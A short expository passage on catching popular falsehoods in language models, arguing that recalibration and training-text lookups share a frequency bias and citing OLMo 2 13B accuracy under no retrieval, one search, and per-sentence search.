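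Combining recalibration with training-text lookups would add little protection against myths, because both methods count frequent mention as support. A system meant to catch popular falsehoods has to check a reliable source even when the model is confident and the claim is common, but it need not search constantly. In tests by Min and colleagues, OLMo 2 13B correctly answered 24.4% of one set of questions without retrieval, 29.7% with a single search before answering, and 14.6% when it searched after every sentence.
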